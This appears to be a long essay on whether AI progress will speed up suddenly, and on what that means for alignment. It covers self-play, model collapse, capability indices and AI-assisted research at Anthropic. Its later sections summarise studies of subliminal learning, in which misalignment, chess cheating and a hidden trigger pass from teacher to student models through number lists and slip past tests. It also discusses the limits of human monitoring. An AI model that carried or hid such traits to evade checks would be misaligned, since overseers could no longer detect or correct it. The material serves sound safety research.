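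Suppose a problem needs three steps in a row, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. If the developer supplies the first two steps, the model succeeds 10% of the time, and practice might raise its success on the last step to 80%. With only the first step supplied, it then succeeds 8% of the time. Once practice has raised its success on the second step to 80% as well, it can attempt the whole problem with a success rate of 6.4%. Supplying partial solutions could therefore give training regular successes to reinforce at every stage. But somebody has to provide those solutions, so the new ability still depends partly on outside data.

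### Problems that a model sets for itself

Self-play removes that help. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent programming problems and solve them. Some problems asked for the output of a short program, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for a program that fitted a set of examples. A computer ran the code to check each answer. The model got no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solved. Otherwise, it got a larger reward for a harder problem, which kept the problems hard but solvable.

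Models with three, seven and 14 billion weights trained this way improved by an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, on tests of coding and mathematics. The self-play contained only code, so the gains in mathematics count against the strictest reading of Pope's rule, on which abilities widen only as far as the data do. However, mathematics and programming are closely related, and the "zero" in the title means only that this stage of training used no human-written problems. Pre-training had already included plenty of mathematics.

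*R-Zero* (2025) tested a similar method without a computer to check the answers. One copy of a model set mathematics problems for another, and the solver's most common answer counted as correct. The models improved, but as the problems grew harder, the most common answer was right less often. This is the weakness Pope predicted, since the judge had no more information than the model it was judging.

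Training on a model's outputs without a judge can go badly wrong. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one wrote, and repeated the process. The text got worse over the generations and ended as repetitive nonsense, a failure known as "model collapse". Rare content disappears first. If 1% of texts mention some fact and a model writes 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, and no later generation can then recover it.

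The result depended on discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model they could solve exactly, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it was ten times the original after ten generations. Accumulating the data kept the error below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total than the one before, so its errors count for less. Developers keep their human text, which makes a general collapse unlikely.

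Keeping the old data prevents decay, but progress also requires someone to pick out the outputs that are better than what came before. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect judge could prevent collapse in two tasks, a matrix calculation and news summarisation. In Byrnes's terms, the early collapse experiments had generation but no selection, and replacing the data also ruled out accumulation.

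The kind of judge available differs greatly between fields:

| Field | What can judge a new idea | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules of the game | The skill carries over to little else |
| Formal mathematics | A proof assistant | It cannot tell which theorems matter |
| Programming | Tests that run the code | The tests may miss errors |
| Biology and engineering | Experiments | Time and cost |
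| Law, philosophy and long-term strategy | Mostly the judgement of people or models | Errors may go unnoticed for years |

Skills from the upper rows may spread to the lower ones. Byrnes notes that developers trained reasoning models on problems with known answers, hoping that better reasoning would carry over. It did to some extent, since the models improved on new scientific and mathematical problems, though he had heard that they became slightly worse at poetry. A perfect checker in a few fields could lead to rapid gains in many if skills spread widely, but otherwise the gains will arrive field by field.

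### Mathematics as a test case

A jump in ability from training on data an AI generates itself should show up first in mathematics, because the work needs no laboratory and proofs can be checked almost perfectly. In early 2025, Byrnes wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. He named AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover as early systems that search for proofs and have a computer check them.

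If such a system produced 500 new theorems, each with a proof in Lean, mathematicians would still have to read the work. A Lean check is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it does not establish that the formal statement means what the paper's title suggests, or that the result is new or important.

If the theorems proved correct and went well beyond the existing literature, they would count against the view that an AI trained on human culture would reach the frontier and then slow down. They would fit Pope's condition, since he named proofs as a field where a model could make a lot of progress by checking its own work. They couldn't show how well the same model would do in a field without a checker.

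They would also leave open Byrnes's third ingredient, accumulation. A model could produce 500 theorems by starting 500 times from the human literature, which would be an impressive amount of generation and selection with no accumulation. It would be a stronger sign if the model proved a theorem, used it to prove a second, and relied on the second for a third that it could not otherwise have reached. Such chains could be found in the Lean proofs, which list the earlier results they depend on, but not in a count of theorems. A shared library of checked proofs would also let a later model use a theorem without working through its proof again, which is how Ruthenis's imaginary mathematicians pass on their work. Somebody would still have to decide which theorems belong in the library, because Lean can't help with that choice.

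## What the record of AI progress shows about sudden releases

Developers have changed their training methods many times, so if training had been discarding a lot of learning, one of those changes might already have released some of it. Pope disputes the prediction that gradient descent will create something inside a model that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them, which should speed up progress many times over. A new method can still help if training wastes little, but more likely by a factor of two or three.

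The best test so far began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Earlier models could write out their reasoning, but the text normally had no effect on their later answers to other users. Developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on its own long attempts at problems, so the steps that lead to right answers change its weights. Learning whether one attempt succeeded provides very little information, but this training lets a model keep some of what it works out.

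### Before and after reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 tests into one score, according to Epoch AI. Most tests stop being informative within one to three years because the leading models get almost everything right. The index therefore links older tests to newer ones. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Release | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
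| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record rose by almost 13 points in the second half of 2024, a rise that would have taken about two years at the earlier pace. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the non-reasoning models that held the record, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the reasoning models. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by 14. On the day o1-preview came out, the second line was 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The record therefore jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then rose a little over twice as fast as before.

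The new pace has hardly changed since. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. None of the models Epoch AI lists from July to mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5. Most of these scores could be off by two or three points in either direction, which could easily hide a small change of pace but not a tenfold one.

Some companies released versions of a model with and without reasoning close together, which gives a cleaner comparison than the record does.

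| Model without reasoning | Index | Reasoning version | Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

The differences equal between two months and a year of progress at the old pace. Even these figures overstate how much learning the new route saved, because a reasoning model also generates more text before it answers. Some of its advantage comes from this extra computation and would disappear if it had to answer immediately.

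Epoch AI's estimates don't agree on when the pace changed. One of its analyses, with data up to December 2025, finds that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, five months before the first reasoning models. The earlier figure rests partly on very uncertain scores from before 2023. A fit with a single bend also gives a single date even if progress sped up gradually, which Epoch AI lists as a weakness of its method. In April 2026, its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared several kinds of curve on four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of them, and for those three, a pair of separate straight lines gave the best predictions.

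Reasoning models may not account for all of the faster progress, since companies were also spending much more on reinforcement learning and on computing for each answer. The essay *METR Time Horizons* considers whether this spending caused a temporary burst. It suggests that reinforcement learning could probably keep growing this fast for little more than another year, after which progress might return to its pre-2024 pace. By mid-2026, growth in the index had not slowed.

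### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia.

Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models were released. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, for example, it would now double every five and grow 5.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, which is again a modest acceleration.

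The horizon depends heavily on how reliable a model has to be. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but that its horizon at 80% was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model's release therefore looks like a leap only at the lower success rate. METR also has too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and it regards values above 16 hours as less reliable, so this measure might have missed any sudden jump since the spring of 2026.

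### An index without a natural unit

A point on the index does not measure an amount of learning, so we can't use the index to conclude that reasoning models doubled the rate at which AI systems learn. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of a step on either scale depends on the assumptions of whoever built it.

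Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14. The table shows the same progress on two other scales. The first is the score on a single test, on which a model with 126 index points would score 50%. The second is some underlying quantity, such as the number of problems a model can solve, that grows tenfold with every 10 index points.

| Year | Index | Score on one test | Underlying quantity |
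|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 23% | 1 |
| 1 | 126 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 132 | 77% | 16 |
| 3 | 146 | 98% | 398 |
| 4 | 160 | 99.9% | 10,000 |

All three columns describe the same models. On the index, the gain in the third year is 2.3 times the gain in the second. On the single test, the yearly gain falls from 27 points to 21. The underlying quantity gains 32 times as much in the third year as in the second, but it would have gained four times as much even if the index had risen by a steady 6 points a year. A doubling of the yearly gain on the index is therefore compatible with a much larger change in learning or a smaller one.

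The index is still useful for detecting a break, because a sudden change in direction on one smooth scale usually appears on others too. We can also use it to estimate how long the same progress would have taken with earlier methods, and that comparison doesn't depend on the size of a point. When o1-preview came out, the record was at a level that models without reasoning didn't reach until February 2025, so the new method saved about five months on that first step.

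Revenue is measured in a natural unit, money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises. If one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

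The best measure for Pope's argument would be how much data or computing a model needs to reach a fixed level of ability. If a new method needed only a thousandth as much of either, that would be a real ratio of learning rates. Anthropic has shown METR its records of data and algorithmic efficiency, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but outsiders can't use them to test Pope's claim.

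### AI systems that do AI research

Pope said that AIs doing AI research is one way progress could speed up without a stock of lost learning. Anthropic has published more about such research than most companies, and its account changed quickly in 2026.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain of this in the report's private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

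METR staff then spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

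Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

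Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. The score of its best released model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 1.7 times as fast, or 1.4 times if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5 in July. The record across all companies kept rising at about 15 points a year, so Anthropic sped up without the frontier speeding up. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026.

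METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of that increase and other new causes contribute 0.2. AI is then responsible for 40% of the current pace, slightly short of the point where Pope expected progress to accelerate, which is when AIs contribute more than humans.

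The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the acceleration could help others go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

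On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

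### From twelvefold to twofold

Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in interviews and informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions in an earlier Anthropic survey.

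Counts of code are less subjective but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

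A large gain for each researcher can also shrink before it affects the pace of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* explains that engineering is only part of research work, that research also needs computing for experiments, and that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. Suppose AI makes half of all research work 12 times faster:

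1. The other half takes as long as before, so researchers get through their work 1.85 times as fast.
2. If work and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing stays the same, algorithms improve by the square root of 1.85, or 1.36 times as fast.
3. If better algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.36 + 0.3, or 1.25 times as fast.

The essay gives a similar figure, about 1.2. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to make about 90% of research work 12 times faster to double overall progress. METR's estimate therefore implies either that AI already helps with nearly all research work at Anthropic, or that this calculation underestimates the effect of something, such as people now choosing better experiments. METR's interviews suggest that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet replace them.

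Whether the process sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first round takes 12 months. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory any number of rounds would fit into four years. If each round needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows even though the AIs keep getting better. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

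A self-sustaining process of this kind could produce the fast rise that Soares and Yudkowsky fear, as Mowshowitz argued in his objection to Pope. So far the measured effect is about twofold at one company, which also fits Pope's expectation that the change will be less abrupt than it was for humans.

### Learning that has not been released yet

Past trends are a poor guide to how much learning remains lost. If a new method raises the share of learning that lasts from 40% to 88%, progress speeds up 2.2-fold and little remains to be gained. Raising the share from 1% to 2.2% gives the same speedup, but retaining all the learning would then speed up progress another 45-fold. The step to reasoning models would look the same in either case.

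The record of human history has the same limitation. In the earlier model of a species with a limited channel, knowledge grows by one unit per generation once the channel is full, whether 100 or 100,000 units are lost with each death. Someone who tracked that species' abilities for a million years therefore could not have estimated the size of the overhang.

The public record also lags behind progress inside companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz remarks that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. A jump inside a company could therefore happen months before outsiders saw it in any index.

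New ways to pass on learning also keep appearing. In 2026, AI agents worked together and shared findings. METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of one such case, a hacking incident. There is no long record of what such sharing adds.

The modest result from reasoning models is reassuring only to the extent that they would have released a large stock of lost learning if one existed. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that it did. If reasoning models had a 50% chance of releasing it, the absence of a large jump lowers that 20% to 11%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls to just 18%. Reinforcement learning draws on a model's attempts at problems with checkable answers, so the result is mostly evidence against a stock of lessons from such attempts. It is much weaker evidence against a stock of lessons from ordinary conversations, which companies have only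 begun to save.

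## What the argument implies for alignment

Gradual progress helps with alignment only if developers can find a problem in one model and fix it before the next model is much more capable. Pope thinks they can. But even if he is right about lost learning, a model's aims could drift during slow progress, and training that keeps useful learning can also keep unintended habits.

### Eight methods and eleven advances

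Pope expects alignment methods to keep working when AIs do AI research, based on how the methods have fared when people do it. He lists eight methods, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, or having a model rewrite its answers to fit written principles. He compares them with eleven advances in capability, including better rules for balancing a model's size against its training data, and designs that let a model look up documents as it writes. He expects no catastrophic clash in any of the 88 pairs.

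He does expect smaller problems. For example, the settings that worked for training on human ratings might stop working when document lookup is added, but engineers could find new ones. His main exception is methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new design may change. He adds that the people behind the advances were not trying to keep alignment methods working, so a deliberate effort should do better.

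This comparison is Pope's judgement. He did not train models to measure the 88 effects, and he invites others to pick a pair and test it. Even if each pair had only a 1% chance of a serious clash, there would be a 59% chance of at least one among the 88. With gradual progress, developers would probably meet that clash while their other methods still worked. If a single training run brought the equivalent of all eleven advances, several methods could fail together.

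The list also includes no advance that lets a model go on learning by itself for months, which is the kind of change that worries Pope's critics most. The list dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and most of its advances make training cheaper, faster or more stable.

Pope sees more risk in models that improve their own training data, but he considers it manageable. He argues that training a model to behave a certain way in one situation mainly makes it behave that way in similar situations. Developers already train on an enormous variety of text, and alignment methods still work on the resulting models, so he thinks any one part of the data is unlikely to ruin a model.

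### The designer who went away

Soares treats people's indifference to genetic fitness as a warning about trained models in new surroundings. Pope replies that brains never stop training, and that people today are new brains that have learned from different experiences rather than Stone Age brains released into the modern world. Byrnes also considers evolution a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a story in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.

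A minor god called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn, and drives to guide the learning, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she wants, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs to suppress their hunger and fertility, and nobody offers their life savings to become a sperm donor.

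Ev stands for AI developers, and her absence stands for a period in which AIs work things out without people understanding and approving each step. People still have the drives Ev installed, but their inventions gave them choices she never saw in her tests. Byrnes also notices that, over time, people have found ways to satisfy many of their drives more directly while doing less for the purpose behind them.

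Other writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. Byrnes thinks there is no answer to whether she should be pleased, because Ev is fictional and he could give her any goal he liked. His point is that she could not predict the result, and an AI developer in her position might get a much worse surprise.

Pope could answer that Ev was away during the period when culture released a huge stock of lost learning. Byrnes replies that Ev would be even more shocked if she left again for another 100,000 years, although people now preserve what they learn through writing, schools and computers. If this plausible forecast is right, the danger comes from long, unsupervised learning in which each idea builds on earlier ones. That requires an AI capable of autonomous learning, but not a stock of lost learning.

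### Optimization slack

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a post from September 2025, tries to join the two views using the idea of "optimization slack", which is how much an inner learning process can do before the outer process corrects it. Brains had a lot of slack because natural selection responded only to whether an animal reproduced, after a lifetime of learning. The post counts both the learning lost with each generation and Ev's long absence as slack, and raises the question of how much slack AI training allows.

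The idea is helpful, but it combines two quantities that can change separately:

| Learner | Learning that is lost | Time between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Animals without culture | Nearly all of it, at death | A lifetime |
| Humans in the story of Ev | Some, and less as culture improves | 100,000 years |
| A model in pre-training | Mostly facts that rarely appear | One training step |
| A model in reinforcement learning | Much of what it works out in an attempt | At least one whole attempt |
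| An AI agent that keeps good notes | Little | As long as its owner leaves it alone |

Pope's argument is about how much learning is lost, so we can't use it to predict how long an AI will go uncorrected. Culture greatly reduced the learning lost between human generations, but it didn't make evolution correct us any sooner. Similarly, an AI agent that kept perfect notes would lose nothing it had learned, but it could still drift for months without correction. Even frequent correction isn't always enough, because gradient descent corrects only what the loss function measures.

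The post suggests a provisional measure of slack, which is the number of computations a model makes between rewards. On that measure, a 10,000-token rollout with one reward has about 10,000 times as much slack as pre-training, where the model can learn from every token. The post also proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment holds up in an unfamiliar situation.

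A commenter doubted that slack is what the two sides disagree about. Evidence of a lot of slack would persuade people who agree with Pope, but finding little would not reassure Soares or Yudkowsky, who are asking what people can and will do with whatever slack there is.

### Closer supervision

Unlike Ev, who never checked on her creations, AI developers can test a model in an isolated computing environment, study its internal workings and monitor it while it works. Byrnes agrees that supervision during the work would make a big difference. He has less confidence in tests before release, because a system that keeps learning will come across ideas and options that no test included. Similarly, he has seen plenty of human behaviour but still can't predict what humanity will become.

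Byrnes also presents a hopeful argument, which he attributes to Pope and to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. A model could therefore learn people's preferences about things that nobody can yet do, and ask them when it was unsure. A commenter added that Ev gave humans only a few crude drives, while AI models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt about events.

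Byrnes answers that today's models can't show whether such aims would survive, because none of them has yet gone through the transition he has in mind. His worry is therefore hard to test in advance, though that doesn't make it wrong. The commenter replies that if progress is continuous, such a transition is unlikely to come without warning. Pope's argument about lost learning supports that reply, but only by removing one possible cause of a sudden change.

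Close supervision also takes more people as AI systems do more. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each write 50 words a second, and a person reads four words a second. The company would need 12,500 people reading at once to keep up. Random checks need far fewer. If reviewers read 1% of sessions and a fault occurs in 300 of them, they have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the 300. But they also have to recognise the fault, and some training data contains faults that no reader could recognise.

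### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work. The basic experiment has five steps:

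1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls, for example. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of arbitrary numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
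5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The student often picks up the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

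In the reproduction, each student trained on 10,000 answers. The effect was especially large when the instruction was about Donald Trump. The control student, a version of the Qwen model, named him in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on the Trump-loving teacher's numbers named him in about 78%. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. A reviewer who read every list would probably have found nothing wrong.

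The effect was far from universal. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

These results challenge Pope's claim that training mainly spreads similar behaviour to similar situations, because continuing a list of numbers has no obvious similarity to naming a politician. A toy model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how the two can be connected. Its answer to number questions is the sum of the weights, and its liking for owls is the first weight alone. Raising the first weight to 1 produces a teacher that likes owls, and also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. A student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to give the number answer 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops when each is 0.5, so the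 student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls.

The starting model matters because the connection could be different in another model. If the number answer were the second weight minus the first, the same training would lower the first weight to −0.5, and the student would dislike owls.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the numbers passed on almost nothing to the student.

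### How much depends on a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition on small models whose starting weights and training data could be varied. Most models in the table have 160 million weights. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, counting only students that scored higher than every control.

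| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

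The result changes when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. In this setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include some for animal names. Blocking those names sharply reduced transfer.

This second setting closely resembles the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used to move lessons from the context window into the weights. Their method preserves nearly everything a model learned in context. Because it too uses the same model as teacher and student, it meets the conditions under which unintended traits pass most easily.

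Researchers disagree about whether the effect would matter outside a laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a common shortcut in which developers train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves when those instructions matched the ones used in training, and 13% did when the instructions were missing. Before training, 9% did.

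In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that LoRA itself is the cause. With about 26,000 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. But with far more data, training all the weights also transferred the preference. Penalties that kept a student's weights small or close to their starting values also made the transfer stronger. The effect depends on the set-up, but a developer can't avoid it just by limiting how much training changes a model.

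### From favourite animals to cheating

A fondness for cats is harmless, so the importance of these experiments depends on which other traits can pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They altered one teacher so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its probabilities for continuing lists of numbers then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

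Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, also trained only on numbers, did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. A developer who tested a student without using any women's names would have missed this behavior. This is a problem for Pope's hope of testing alignment along the way, because gradual progress gives developers more chances to test, but they still need to know what to test for.

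Abilities also passed from teacher to student. One teacher model learned to count letters, then wrote ordinary answers to unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. A student built from a different base model than the teacher's did not improve. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer can happen but do not estimate how often it happens in commercial training. In every case, the student acquired less of the trait than the teacher had.

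Misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student even if the teacher writes nothing. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. A student then wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher only scored the likelihood of each token. The student became misaligned, more so than a student that copied the teacher's text. A well-aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's alignment.

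### Keeping accidents along with lessons

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose, and only the transfer was hidden. The experiments don't show how many unintended traits commercial models have. But if such traits exist, they can build up over generations of models, as knowledge does in a culture. The less each generation loses in passing them on, the more can build up.

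Pope treats starting each large model from fresh weights as a small waste of learning. Fresh weights are also a safeguard for alignment, because Tang and colleagues found that a preference transfers much more weakly through numbers when models have different starting weights. A developer who recovers old learning by building each model on the last, or by distilling a model into its own successor, gives up part of that safeguard. Even fresh weights are not a complete safeguard, because ordinary text can carry a preference between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened even after a judging model, told exactly which preference to look for, had filtered the text. Later investigators found that people and AI judges could often still spot faint traces of the preference in the filtered text.

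If Pope is right about lost learning, unintended habits would build up slowly, and developers would have time to look for them and retrain. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on almost any one kind of good answer reduced misaligned answers to near zero, whatever kind of bad answer had caused the misalignment. If Pope is wrong, a sudden gain in ability would amplify whatever habits a model had inherited, and developers might have no time to retrain it.

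Either way, developers would have to check more than the training text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes in a student's weights, without seeing the data that caused them. Testing the teacher also helps, but it can miss part of what a student will inherit. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences in tests could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference had appeared in the teachers' own training documents.
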